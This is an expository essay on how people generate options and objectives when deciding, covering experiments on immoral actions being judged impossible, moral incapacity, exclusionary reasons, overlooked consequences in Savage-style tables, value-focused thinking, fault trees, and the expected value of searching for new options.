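A few studies examine something closer to considered values than to likes. *What Comes to Mind? A Mix of What's Likely and What's Good* asked people for the first number that came to mind for everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person could watch in a day. Their answers tended to fall between the amounts they considered average and ideal. An ideal amount of television involves a judgment about how to live, so this is some evidence that such judgments affect what people think of. But participants were naming quantities rather than courses of action, and they were not making a decision.

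Verplanken and Holland's *Motivated decision-making* (2002) reports six experiments on people's own values. Reminding people of environmental values made them pay more attention to environmental information, give it more weight and choose greener products, but only if those values were central to how they saw themselves. This is good evidence that people's values can affect their attention and choices once something brings those values to mind. It does not show that the values led anyone to think of a new option.

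None of these experiments measured people's values first and then tested whether those values predicted the options they thought of. Researchers could adapt the months task to do this. They could measure how much each participant cares about animal shelters and about homeless people, then link some months to donations for the shelters and others to equal donations for homeless people. Everyone would get the same training, so familiarity with the months could not explain any differences between participants. If people who care more about animals later thought of the animal months more often during an unrelated task, their values would have influenced which options came to mind. A further test could give participants a new problem without any training, to see whether people's values can bring to mind an option that has never rewarded them.

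## Options that are ruled out before they are weighed

People's choices rarely show whether they rejected an option or never considered it. Some vegetarians still think of steak and have to turn it down every time, while others report that they no longer think of meat when they plan a meal, but they may all eat the same dinners.

### Four honest reports

Suppose the hospital board wants an interpreter for the clinic but has no money for one. The health authority pays clinics according to how many patients they report, and it never checks the numbers. Ruth, who fills in the report, could add a few hundred patients, but she reports the true number. She might be honest for any of four reasons.

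Inflating the number may never occur to her. She thinks only of a charity appeal and student volunteers, and picks the volunteers. Or Amir may suggest it, half joking, and she feels that she could not do it, almost as if it were physically impossible. Or she may see that she could easily do it, but follow the board's rule against misreporting without asking how much good the money would do. Finally, she may weigh the interpreter, which she counts as a gain of 10 units of utility, against the unfairness to other clinics, which she counts as a loss of 12, and decide against it.

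Expected utility explains Ruth's honesty only if she weighed the option of inflating the number. In that case, she would inflate it if the interpreter were worth 15 units. A more valuable interpreter would make no difference if the idea had never occurred to her, if it seemed impossible, or if she was simply following the rule. But if the idea has just not occurred to her, she may stop being honest as soon as somebody mentions it. The board's rule also differs from a heavy penalty in her utility function. A penalty of 1,000 units would stop her from misreporting to get an interpreter, but not to get a new hospital worth 1,500. The rule has no such threshold, although she could still decide to break it.

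### Getting Josh to the airport

Most of the experiments concern options that seem impossible. *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) reported three studies of how people judge possibility with and without time to think. In an example Phillips gives, Josh is driving to the airport when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. Participants judged whether he could hail a taxi (an ordinary action), fix the car by banging on it (improbable), teleport to the airport (physically impossible), sneak onto public transport (immoral) or sell his car for a ride (irrational). The studies used 144 such events. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least that long.

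The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* reports that people called a quarter of immoral actions impossible when they had time to reflect, and as many as half when hurried. TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* gives lower figures, reporting that people rarely called immoral or irrational solutions impossible after reflection but did so almost 40 per cent of the time when hurried. In both accounts, hurried people still called at least half of the immoral actions possible.

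The researchers found something similar when they asked what a person "could", "might" or "may" do. They also studied judgments that depend on what else a person could have done, such as whether somebody was forced to act. These judgments matched people's hurried judgments of what was possible rather than their considered ones. For example, if Josh could have caught his flight only by stealing a car, people might say he was forced to miss it.

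Guessing alone probably doesn't explain why hurried people called more immoral actions impossible. To raise the share from 25 to 40 per cent, they would have had to guess on 60 per cent of trials. They would then have called about 30 per cent of ordinary actions impossible too, but TheScienceBreaker's account reports no real difference for those.

In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022) repeated the comparison with 240 actions in 12 scenarios. In one scenario, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and discovers that it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. She could serve ice cream instead, lie that the cake is nut-free, postpone the party for a month, discover a nut-free cake in the house, or zap the nuts from the cake. Again, people were more likely to call immoral and irrational actions impossible when they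 answered quickly. They were less likely to call physically impossible actions impossible when they answered quickly, so haste did not simply make them answer "impossible" more often.

Acierno and colleagues also asked 584 people moral questions about the same actions, such as whether each was acceptable or should be done. When people answered quickly, they more often condemned actions that were improbable, irrational or physically impossible, even ones that seem odd to disapprove of, such as Emily finding a spare cake. The researchers conclude that quick moral judgments reflect a quick sense of what is possible.

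Another explanation is that people with a second and a half to answer judge roughly whether an action is sensible, whichever question the experimenter asks. Answers to five different moral questions about the immoral actions did become much more similar under time pressure, with the average correlation between them rising from 0.23 to 0.83. If hurried people blur questions in this way, those who call an action "impossible" may be doing little more than rejecting it.

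Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, also replicated the basic effect in a registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect data. The effect depended on how immoral the action was, for example killing a person versus torturing a child. They also tested a war setting, where soldiers may kill combatants but not non-combatants. They expected these norms to change what people judged possible, but the war setting did not have the predicted effect. People's quick sense of what is possible may not adjust easily to the norms of an unusual situation.

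### Children who say that nobody could lie

Young children call immoral actions impossible even without time pressure. In *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, Shtulman and Phillips (2018) interviewed 80 children and 101 adults about problems like that of Melissa, a girl who misses her mother at school and doesn't want to go. They asked whether, in real life, Melissa could snap her fingers and make it Saturday, bring her mother to all her classes, wear her pajamas to school to cheer herself up, or lie that school is closed. The table shows how often people said each kind of event could happen.

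| Kind of event | Younger children (3.5 to 5.8 years) | Older children (6.4 to 10.5 years) | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | 31% | 14% | 2% |
| Improbable | 53% | 79% | 83% |
| Unconventional | 56% | 91% | 97% |
| Immoral | 53% | 89% | 96% |

The younger children said that nearly half of the immoral events could not happen. They said this more often about physically impossible events, so they did distinguish between the two kinds. In an unpublished study by Phillips and Paul Bloom, however, four- and five-year-olds rejected both kinds equally often.

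Children might have taken "could it happen?" to mean "would it normally happen?" Shtulman and Phillips therefore asked another 74 children whether the events would require magic or could get somebody punished. The results were similar, which makes this misunderstanding less likely.

These answers are puzzling because, as Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Denying the possible*, children have probably seen many of the violations they call impossible, and commit some themselves. A child who has never come across a pet peacock might reasonably doubt that anyone has one, but most children know that people lie.

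One explanation is that young children do not fully separate what can happen from what should. If that were the only reason, they would deny that forbidden actions are possible more strongly than they deny merely strange ones, but Goulding and colleagues report that studies consistently find the opposite. Another theory is that children call an event possible if they can remember something like it. This explains why hearing about a pet elephant makes them more willing to accept that someone could have a pet zebra, but not why they deny that anyone could lie to a parent.

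Someone can call a kind of action impossible and still think of it when it would be useful. For example, a child who says that lying is impossible may still lie about brushing their teeth, and to do that the child must have thought of lying.

### Why bad options might drop out

A person deciding what to do could take an endless number of actions, most of them useless. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) propose a general theory of which possible actions people consider. They review research from across the cognitive sciences and conclude that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable.

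They argue that this bias probably exists because it helps people make decisions. Evaluating actions that are very unlikely or usually turn out badly is mostly a waste of time, so a mind that starts with likely and generally valuable actions will find a good one sooner. People then rely on much the same set of possibilities for other tasks, such as explaining events or judging what somebody else could have done. The theory extends the idea that cached value brings options to mind, with immoral actions as one class of generally bad options.

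Phillips and Knobe give examples from those other tasks in *The psychological representation of modality*. When people imagine how events might have gone differently, they tend to imagine probable events and morally good ones. They also use the same words for physical and moral limits, as in "Particles can't go faster than the speed of light" and "You can't keep treating her that way." In each case, the speaker considers only some possibilities, limited by physics in the first sentence and by morality in the second, and says that the action happens in none of them.

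Phillips and Knobe doubt that people leave out immoral actions only because most people rarely do them, partly because of a study of how people judge causes. People tend to pick out immoral actions as the causes of an outcome, much as they pick out improbable events. In the study, they still did so when the immoral action was very likely and the harmless alternative very unlikely, so improbability cannot be the whole explanation.

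It is unclear whether "generally valuable" means valuable to the person or by shared moral standards. If the default set reflects what has worked for the person, a fare-dodger who never gets caught should easily think of sneaking onto trains and see it as entirely possible. If it reflects shared moral standards, fare-dodging should seem less possible even to someone who does it every day. In Neuroscience News' *The Impossibility of Immorality*, Phillips proposes a related test with people who have psychopathic tendencies, who might not show the effect at all. The main experiments compared hurried with unhurried people, so comparing people with different values would help show whether their own values limit their options.

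### Called impossible, or never thought of

Participants in these experiments read each action before they judged it, so they didn't have to come up with options such as sneaking onto a train themselves. The results therefore show that people may quickly dismiss an immoral option once it is presented to them, but not that immoral options fail to come to mind.

There is some support for the idea that actions people quickly judge impossible also fail to come to mind as options. If people judge possibility quickly by checking a default set of actions, and draw their options from the same set, then an action missing from it would both seem impossible and fail to come to mind. This account fits Srinivasan and colleagues' finding that people's first ideas tended to be more moral than their later ones, though that finding has other explanations. Murder comes to mind easily when people try to think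 of crimes, so morality can at most keep such actions from coming to mind when people are looking for something to do.

A better test would ask people to list ways for Josh to reach the airport, without suggesting any. Researchers would need to compare immoral solutions with permissible ones that are equally common, effective and easy to remember. They could then ask participants whether they had thought of the solutions missing from their lists and rejected them. Some people might not admit they had thought of stealing a car, so the researchers would also need a less direct measure, such as how quickly participants recognise the word "steal".

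Savani and co-authors (2018) came closer to measuring the effect of people's own moral views, although they too supplied the options. In eight studies with 2,217 people, participants who saw a set of options as morally relevant felt they had less of a choice than those who saw the same options as morally neutral. People also looked less at the option they eventually rejected when the options on a screen were morally relevant. This suggests that a moral view can cut an evaluation short, although people must still notice an option at least briefly before they can look away from it.

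### "I can't"

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams wrote that when a person's values rule out an action, it is often best if the action never comes to mind. He imagined people discussing how to deal with business or political rivals, one of whom says that they could of course have the rivals killed but should set that aside from the start. The speaker has rejected murder, but most people would be uneasy that he needed to reject it.

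Williams's later paper *Moral Incapacity* (1993) concerns actions that a person has thought of but cannot bring themselves to do. If Ruth can't lift a filing cabinet, she may try and will fail. If she says she can't falsify the report, she means that she can't bring herself to do it, although she is physically able to. As Panizza explains, Williams thought that people endorse their moral incapacities, or would on reflection, because they fit their idea of what is good, whereas someone with a fear of heights may badly want to be rid of it. Williams also thought that a moral incapacity lets others predict what a person will do in a way that an ordinary choice does not.

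Harry Frankfurt called similar limits "the unthinkable." In *On the Necessity of Ideals* (1993), he described a mother who decides after careful thought that giving up her child for adoption would be best, and then finds that she cannot go through with it. An option can therefore be unthinkable in his sense even after someone has considered it and judged it best. Frankfurt held that such limits help make people who they are. The mother may also learn from hers that she cares more about keeping her child than she had realised. But if her first judgment was right, the child misses out on a better home.

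Williams and Frankfurt both describe limits on what a person can will, while the experiments measured what people say is possible. Someone who rarely calls lying impossible may still be unable to lie to a friend, so the experiments cannot show how common moral incapacities are.

### Reasons that drop out

John McDowell's idea of silencing concerns the reasons for an option rather than the option itself. He argued that when a virtuous person sees what a situation requires, this can silence the reasons for doing anything else, instead of outweighing them. Suppose Ruth sees that inflating the report would take money from patients at other clinics. If this silences her reason for cheating, the prospect of getting an interpreter no longer counts in favour of cheating at all. McDowell was following Aristotle, who distinguished a virtuous person from one who feels a strong pull towards doing wrong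 and resists it.

One objection is that the old man in the waiting room still needs an interpreter, and a kind person would surely regret leaving him without one. McDowell can reply that Ruth may regret this without treating it as a reason to cheat. It is hard for an observer to tell whether she treats it as a reason, but offering her a bigger bribe would help. If she would cheat for enough money, her reason for cheating had only been outweighed rather than ruled out.

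Joseph Raz explained how rules can exclude reasons even when the person following them has no special virtue. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he defined an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In his example, a friend offers Ann an investment late one evening and needs an answer by midnight. She is too tired to trust her judgment, so she turns the offer down without deciding whether the investment is good. Her tiredness is an exclusionary reason because it counts against acting on her own assessment of the investment, not against the investment itself.

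The board's rule could work in the same way, by stopping Ruth from acting on the clinic's need for money. It could exclude only some reasons. For example, the board might allow an exception if someone's life were at stake, but not for the clinic's ordinary needs.

Raz holds that an exclusionary reason rules out acting on the excluded reasons but not thinking about them. Ruth could spend an hour working out what the extra money would buy and still follow the rule, but then the rule would save her no effort. She also has to recognise an option as misreporting before she can apply the rule. If someone suggests counting telephone calls as visits, and she sees this only as a way to tidy the paperwork, she may break the rule without noticing.

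### Vegans and meat

Panizza argues that eating meat has become morally impossible for some vegans. Eating meat may not occur to them when they choose what to eat, just as it does not occur to most people to test a new knife by stabbing a neighbour. Or they may see others eating meat and be unable to regard it as something they could do themselves. One may lead to the other, and the boundary between them can blur.

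Panizza's evidence includes a study in which vegetarians and vegans said what they would do if a host served them meat and refusing would be embarrassing. Most said they would refuse, and some said they could not eat it. One participant explained, "Even to be polite socially I just couldn't do it." Panizza suggests that this person did not weigh politeness against the animal's death, because eating meat was impossible for them and so politeness was no longer a consideration.

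These answers support her claim that meat can seem impossible to people who have thought of it. They are weaker evidence that meat never occurs to people, because the question itself mentioned it, as any direct question about meat would. Researchers could instead ask vegans and meat-eaters to plan a meal aloud from the same full fridge and compare what they mention. But they would have to allow for how often each group had cooked meat recently.

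Many vegans start with an ordinary decision, and Panizza says that eating meat is more likely to become impossible for them some time later. This delay would be expected if cached values change slowly as people cook and enjoy other meals. Panizza instead draws on Murdoch's view of attention to argue that people who learn about animals' lives, or spend time with animals, may come to see them as fellow creatures rather than food.

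If Panizza is right, a person may consider fewer options because they understand the situation better. But a short list of options doesn't prove understanding. Panizza notes that many people eat meat without ever having chosen to. A lifelong meat-eater may not think of lentils for much the same reason that a vegan doesn't think of lamb. She also cites surveys that link knowledge of the animal industry with rejecting animal products, but this could be because people who already dislike the industry read more about it.

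### What a short list costs

Besides saving time, ruling options out early may help people resist temptation. In the Harvard Gazette, Cushman suggests that people may find it easier to do the right thing if the wrong thing seems impossible, because admitting that it is possible could make it tempting. Someone who sees a colleague's candy bar and never thinks of taking it does not have to resist the urge. The idea is plausible, but the hurried judgments do not test it. To do that, researchers would have to find out whether people who quickly call stealing impossible also steal less. Some young children call lying impossible and still lie, which is a reason to doubt the idea.

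A person who rules out options this way may also miss good ones that resemble bad ones. Suppose the health authority's form counts only patients who saw a doctor, and many people at Ruth's clinic give up and go home because nobody can interpret for them. She could openly ask the authority to count them too. If she recoils from any thought of raising the number, she may not think of this, although it is honest and might bring in money for the interpreter. Similarly, trading a car for a ride to the airport is usually foolish, but it may be sensible if the car is nearly worthless and the flight is the last one out before a storm.

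People also need to foresee what others might do. In the Neuroscience News article, Cushman asks whether the effect is a "horrible blind spot", since anyone who assumed that others could not behave badly would be easy to cheat. He and Phillips suggest that people may switch between two ways of thinking about possibilities, using a morally restricted one to govern their own actions and think about people close to them, and a less restricted one to consider what others might do to them. In *Multiple Systems for Modal Cognition*, Phillips and Cushman likewise argue that adults keep an early-developing system that treats norm violations as impossible, alongside a later ability to think about possibilities regardless of what is normal.

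Adults with time to think usually accept that immoral actions are possible, which supports part of this reply. But hurried participants still often said that Josh could not sneak onto a train, even though they were judging neither themselves nor someone close to them. They may have put themselves in his place while trying to solve his problem. To test this, researchers could ask hurried people what a stranger might do to them, such as steal their luggage while they look for a taxi. If the reply is right, people should call far fewer of these actions impossible.

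Even if people can think about wrongdoing in this less restricted way, something has to prompt them to do it. Ruth would probably say yes at once if an auditor asked her whether a clerk at another clinic could inflate the figures, but she may never suggest that the authority check the figures if nobody asks.

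## Which consequences are counted

People can think of the right options and still choose badly because they leave out some of the consequences. In Savage's omelet example, a man who breaks a rotten egg into the bowl loses the omelet and five good eggs, and Savage's table lists only those losses. Savage mentions later, after drawing up the table, that the man would also have to appease his "justifiably furious wife".

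Suppose he counts her fury as a loss of 8, on the scale where each egg in the omelet is worth 1.

| Act | Egg good (0.95) | Egg rotten (0.05) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 6 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 5.3 |
| Break into saucer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.45 |
| Throw away | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The bowl's value falls from 5.7 to 5.3 and the saucer becomes the best act, although the probabilities and the rule for choosing are unchanged. Any loss above 5 would also put the saucer ahead, because the bowl led by only 0.25 and the man has a one-in-twenty chance of ruining the eggs.

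Savage dealt with this by adding acts, such as having toast if the omelet is spoiled. But toast doesn't help the man's wife, and he can compare the longer list of acts properly only if he also counts her reaction.

### Whose interests, and how far ahead

Savage's definition of a consequence is too broad to help the man decide what to write down. The loss of 8 could represent an unpleasant morning for him, or the disappointment of his wife, who broke the eggs and was looking forward to the omelet. The difference matters if he thinks of buying five more eggs and hiding what happened. That would spare him the unpleasant morning, but if he cares about being honest with her, he would have to count the deception as a new loss.

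Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, credits the philosopher John Broome with the point that an action's consequences can fall on different people, at different times and places, as well as in different states of the world. Whether ordering a cold beer is good depends on who will drink it and when. A table like Savage's has one cell for each act in each state, so whoever fills it in has to combine all these effects into a single entry, and anyone they forget is left out of the calculation.

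Another of Bradley's examples is a plan to hand out free condoms, which would make infection less likely in each encounter but might also lead people to have more sex. If the risk per encounter fell by 40 per cent and encounters rose by 25 per cent, infections would fall by only 25 per cent, since 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75. An official who cares only about infections will count the extra sex only for its effect on infections. Others may think the extra sex good or bad in itself, so people who accept all of these figures can still disagree about the plan.

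People also have to decide how far ahead to look. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, give the example of a new factory, whose owners may want to build it quickly and cheaply but also to have room to expand later. Drawing on research about how people think about time, they suggest that decision makers tend to list either short-run or long-run aims but not both. Suppose one site costs $2 million less, and the other offers an even chance of an expansion worth $6 million in today's money. Owners who count only the consequences up to opening day will pick the cheaper site and give up an expected net gain of $1 million.

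A business case shows whose interests people list when asked directly. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) describes how Keeney helped Seagate Software, a company assembled from about a dozen others, define its purpose. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asking what they hoped the company would achieve and then raising groups they had said little about, such as customers, shareholders and society. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. All 12 executives named something about building a good software organisation, 9 mentioned the satisfaction of employees, 7 shareholders and 6 customers, and only one named an objective for society.

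When Keeney showed the managers the combined list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted. On average, each had named only 36 per cent of its objectives. But it is easy to agree with a colleague's objective in a meeting, so some of the other 11 may not have cared much about society even after they saw it on the list.

### How finely to distinguish outcomes

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps because heights frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the Alps, he picks the Alps because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, so no assignment of utilities to the three options can represent them.

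Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the Alps, because only the second is cowardly. He can then rank four outcomes consistently: home instead of Rome, Rome, the Alps, and home instead of the Alps.

But anybody can use this defence. Suppose someone would swap an apple for a pear, the pear for a plum, and the plum for an apple. They can say that an apple they chose over a plum is a different outcome from an apple they could have swapped for a pear. If people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, no pattern of choices is inconsistent, so the theory rules nothing out.

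Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice passes this test if avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference. The fruit-swapper fails it unless they can explain what is better about one of the apples. The theory can then constrain some preferences again, but only by relying on judgments about what is worth caring about, which Savage's postulates do not supply. Anyone who thinks, like David Hume, that preferences cannot be criticised as irrational will object to those judgments.

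A weaker rule would let people draw any distinction they really care about. Their other choices can provide evidence of whether they care. Maurice's explanation is more believable if he also speaks up at work when he is frightened than if he worries about cowardice only when somebody points out the circle in his preferences. Unlike Broome's rule, this one accepts strange concerns as long as people hold them steadily.

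The way a result comes about can also be part of the outcome. The economist Peter Diamond made this point in 1967 against applying Savage's reasoning to choices between people. Suppose the clinic's interpreter has time for one more patient, two patients need her equally, and helping either is worth 10. Ruth wants to toss a coin. If the only outcomes are that one patient or the other gets help, tossing is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, the same as picking someone, so she has no reason to prefer it. If she adds 2 for giving both patients a fair chance, tossing is worth 12. Amir adds nothing for this and subtracts 1 for the time the toss takes, so for him tossing is worth 9. They agree about who might get help and with what probability, but they disagree about tossing because Ruth counts the fair chance as part of the outcome and Amir doesn't.

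Broome accepts outcomes of this kind, but they fit awkwardly into Savage's framework. As Bradley explains, Savage requires consequences to be logically independent of states, so that any consequence can be paired with any state. Ruth would therefore have to rank an impossible act, one that makes the first patient win the toss even when the coin comes up for the second. Bolker and Jeffrey's framework avoids the problem because it doesn't require this independence.

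### From objectives to options

In Keeney's value-focused thinking, people decide what counts before looking at options. They first define the decision, identify everything it should achieve, and then create alternatives (Keeney, 2021).

Suppose the hospital board tries this. Its members write down whatever they want for the clinic, including numbered tickets, less typing, shorter waits and a fair queue, then ask why each item matters. They want tickets to make the queue fair, so tickets are an option rather than an objective. They want less typing to shorten the waits, so less typing is a means. If they want short waits and a fair queue for their own sake, these are ends, which Keeney calls fundamental objectives.

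The board should compare options by the ends alone. If it gave marks for both less typing and shorter waits, it would count the same benefit twice. But both ends and means can suggest options. Asking how else to reduce typing might lead someone to propose that patients fill in the form at home, and asking how else to make the queue fair might lead someone to propose that a receptionist walk round the room. Bond and colleagues point out that the same thing can be a means for one person and an end for another. Some students want knowledge only because it will raise their salary, while others enjoy having it.

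### Objectives that people leave out

The procedure assumes that people can say what they want. To test this, Bond and colleagues asked business students to list every objective that mattered to them in a decision of their own. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of about 30 objectives and marked the ones they had already thought of. Two groups considered their past choice of business school, and a third considered the summer internship they were still choosing.

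| Decision | People analysed | Relevant objectives they had listed | Relevant objectives they had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, full-time students | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, executives | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The internship group still missed objectives despite having a week to think and a reminder halfway through. People also missed objectives they considered important. The executives ranked their ten most important objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five per cent had not listed the objective they now ranked first, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. The internship group rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

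The researchers checked whether students would rate any sensible-sounding objective as important by adding one that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings. It averaged only 2.9, so the students were not calling everything important. Still, someone can sincerely rate an objective highly and give it little weight when they choose. The researchers did not track the students' choices, and Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that missing objectives made anyone's decision worse.

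In a 2010 paper, the same researchers studied why people overlook objectives. They asked students to list what mattered in buying a poster, showed them what they had missed, and asked for an explanation. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said their thinking had been too narrow and about a third that it had been too shallow. The researchers also divided the objectives from their earlier studies into four categories. In the first of these studies, students had listed an average of 2.60 objectives from their best-covered category and 0.58 from their worst, where an even spread would have given 1.84 and 1.36. This is weaker evidence of narrow thinking than it seems, because the researchers ranked each person's categories by how many objectives that person had listed from them. The top category would therefore come out ahead partly by luck even if people thought about all four equally.

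One experiment tested ways to help people think of more of their objectives. In it, 158 new business students listed their objectives for choosing a school, starting with a blank page, category headings such as personal costs and professional benefits, or four examples. Students given examples later identified an average of 10.8 relevant objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 in each of the other groups. The examples may have kept them thinking about similar objectives. The headings led students to write more items but not to miss fewer objectives.

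In the largest experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship, then tried to add more. All but one of the groups read that people usually miss more than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones matter just as much as the ones they list.

| Request | Objectives added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
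| Warning, add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, with four categories | 3.56 | 81% |

People who only reviewed their lists of objectives mostly thought they had finished. The warning made the biggest difference, and asking for a high number helped further. Students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones (7.23 and 7.28), which suggests they weren't just padding their lists to reach the target. Bond and colleagues recommend that people make a list alone, try to double it, and only then look at anyone else's.

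### Whether objectives lead to better options

*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of whether thinking about objectives gives people more and better options. According to *Entscheiden ohne Tunnelblick*, a Universität Bayreuth press release on the research, about 200 students listed options for a decision about an internship and then saw a master list of options. They had thought of only 37 per cent of the options they now considered relevant. Only 44 per cent of the students had thought of the option they later rated best, and 10 per cent had thought of all their top three.

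In one problem, an intern decides halfway through his internship that he wants a permanent job at the company. Most students suggested working longer hours, trying harder or taking on responsibility. Few thought of having him ask his boss what he would have to do to get the job. The other suggestions would achieve little if the boss did not know he was interested.

In further tests with about 400 students, those who had their own objectives clearly in mind thought of twice as many options as those who had not considered theirs. In 58 per cent of these cases, the set of options later got a higher rating. The most effective aid was a master list of objectives with instructions for using it to look for options, which raised the number of options by 53 per cent. Siebert and Keeney report that objectives improved both the number and the quality of options. According to the press release, extra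 time was no substitute for thinking about objectives.

A later study, *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, reports that prompting people with objectives improved their options whether or not they had experience with the decision. This makes it less likely that objectives help only by making up for knowledge that beginners lack.

The evidence is mixed. Selart and Johansen (2011), in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management*, asked 65 human-resources employees of a large Swedish organisation how it could save 20,000 kronor in the coming year. Half also received a set of objectives that a good solution would achieve. Employees given objectives produced about 12 ideas each, while the others produced about 17. Raters who did not know which group an idea came from scored the ideas from the group with objectives 4.38 out of 5 for innovativeness,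 compared with 3.42 for the rest.

But the raters did not judge whether the ideas would save money. The group with objectives suggested more planning, more staff surveys and bigger health programmes, which might well cost more than 20,000 kronor. The objectives seem to have led some people to answer a broader question than the researchers asked. That could be useful if the organisation had stated its problem too narrowly, but a nuisance if it only needed to save money.

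The difference in numbers may come from who supplied the objectives. In León's 1999 study, participants who wrote their own objectives before looking for solutions produced more solutions, and more varied ones, than people who worked in the opposite order. The employees in Selart and Johansen's study worked with objectives that somebody else had chosen. However, Siebert and Keeney's most effective aid was also a list that other people had prepared. Some of its benefit could come from having any set of varied hints, rather than from thinking about what one values. Researchers could test this by giving another group equally varied hints unrelated to objectives, such as a list of people and places involved in the decision.

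### Missing branches

In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a fault tree leaves out something important. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with branches for causes such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a last branch for all other problems. One group estimated how often each branch would be the cause. Another group did the same for a tree with several branches removed.

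The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen from about 8 per cent to about 47 per cent. It rose to only 14 per cent. People gave most of the missing probability to the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. People also thought a branch more important when the tree showed it as two branches, so dividing a list differently can affect judgments even when nothing is missing.

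Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same basic effect among managers in the hospitality industry in 1988. Russo and Kolzow then tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). People may not think of causes that the tree doesn't show. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and put a faulty starter motor in the battery branch. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything that matters. The experiment mainly supported the first explanation, though uncertainty about where causes belong sometimes made the error worse.

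These experiments concern the probability of causes, so they do not directly show that people overlook missing consequences. But a table of consequences usually has no entry for "everything else", which gives people even less reason to look for gaps. Adding that entry might not help much. The students who only had to review their objectives were in effect answering "anything else?", and four in five added nothing.

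### Whether a complete utility function settles the matter

Defenders of standard decision theory can say that utility already includes all of this. If the man's utility function is complete, it assigns a low number to any outcome in which his wife is furious, so the original table had a wrong number in it. They are right about what would make his choice correct. A complete function would also show which omissions are harmless, since leaving out her anger doesn't change his choice if it lowers utility by less than 5.

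Nobody can list everything that matters to them, so Bradley suggests including a feature if it affects how the options compare and the person can judge it. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should consider rain, but can ignore dust storms on Mars. They can also ignore how hungry they will be, because the umbrella makes no difference to that.

Which features pass this test depends on what the person values, as it did for Jones and his neighbour. Those values need not be precise. The man can decide whether to include his wife's anger by judging roughly whether it would be worse than losing five eggs. But he has to think of her anger first, and having a utility function does not ensure that he will. Similarly, the executives who failed to list their most important objective presumably already cared about it.

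For the same reason, a person's choices can mislead anyone who tries to infer their utilities. If the man uses the bowl, an observer may conclude that his wife's anger matters little to him, when he only forgot about it. Bond and colleagues similarly warn that models of choice built from the factors people say are important will often leave out others that matter just as much. Two husbands with the same complete utility function and the same doubts about the egg could choose differently, one using the bowl and the other the saucer, because only one thought of his wife's anger before choosing.

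## Extending decision theory to new options and new possibilities

The man in the kitchen won't think of his wife by calculating with the entries already in his table. But he could treat making the table as a choice too, and decide whether to think for another minute before he breaks the egg. If that works, decision theory covers at least some of the steps it seemed to leave out.

### Whether to look for another option

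Suppose there is a better act he has not thought of. Rotten eggs tend to float, so he could put the sixth egg in a glass of water. For simplicity, assume that this test is always right and that the trouble of doing it lowers the value of each outcome by 0.1. A good egg then gives him 5.9, and a rotten one gives him 4.9, because he throws it away and makes the omelet with five. The test has an expected value of 0.95 × 5.9 + 0.05 × 4.9 = 5.85, more than any of Savage's three acts.

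The man can't choose the test before he thinks of it, but he can choose to search. If q is the probability that he finds the better option, searching is worth

q × (value of the new option − value of the best known option) − cost of searching

Suppose a minute's thought gives him an even chance of thinking of the test but lowers his utility by 0.1. The test is worth 5.85 whether or not he counts his wife's anger, because it never ruins the omelet. If he leaves out her anger, his best known act is the bowl at 5.7. The expected gain from searching is then 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, which is less than 0.1, so he should stop searching. If he counts her anger, his best known act is the saucer at 5.45. The expected gain rises to 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, so he should keep thinking.

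His values therefore affect how long he should search, as well as which act he should choose. If he counts her anger, searching is worthwhile when his chance of success is above one in four. If he ignores it, the chance must be above two in three. Someone who forgets a drawback of their best option will also tend to stop looking too soon. Attitudes to risk may matter too. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, cite a proof by the economist John Quiggin that, in his model, becoming aware of more possibilities is worth more to people who are more averse to risk.

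The weak point of this calculation is that it needs a probability and a value for something the man can't yet describe. He may be able to estimate both roughly if he has been in many similar situations and remembers how often a minute's thought helped.

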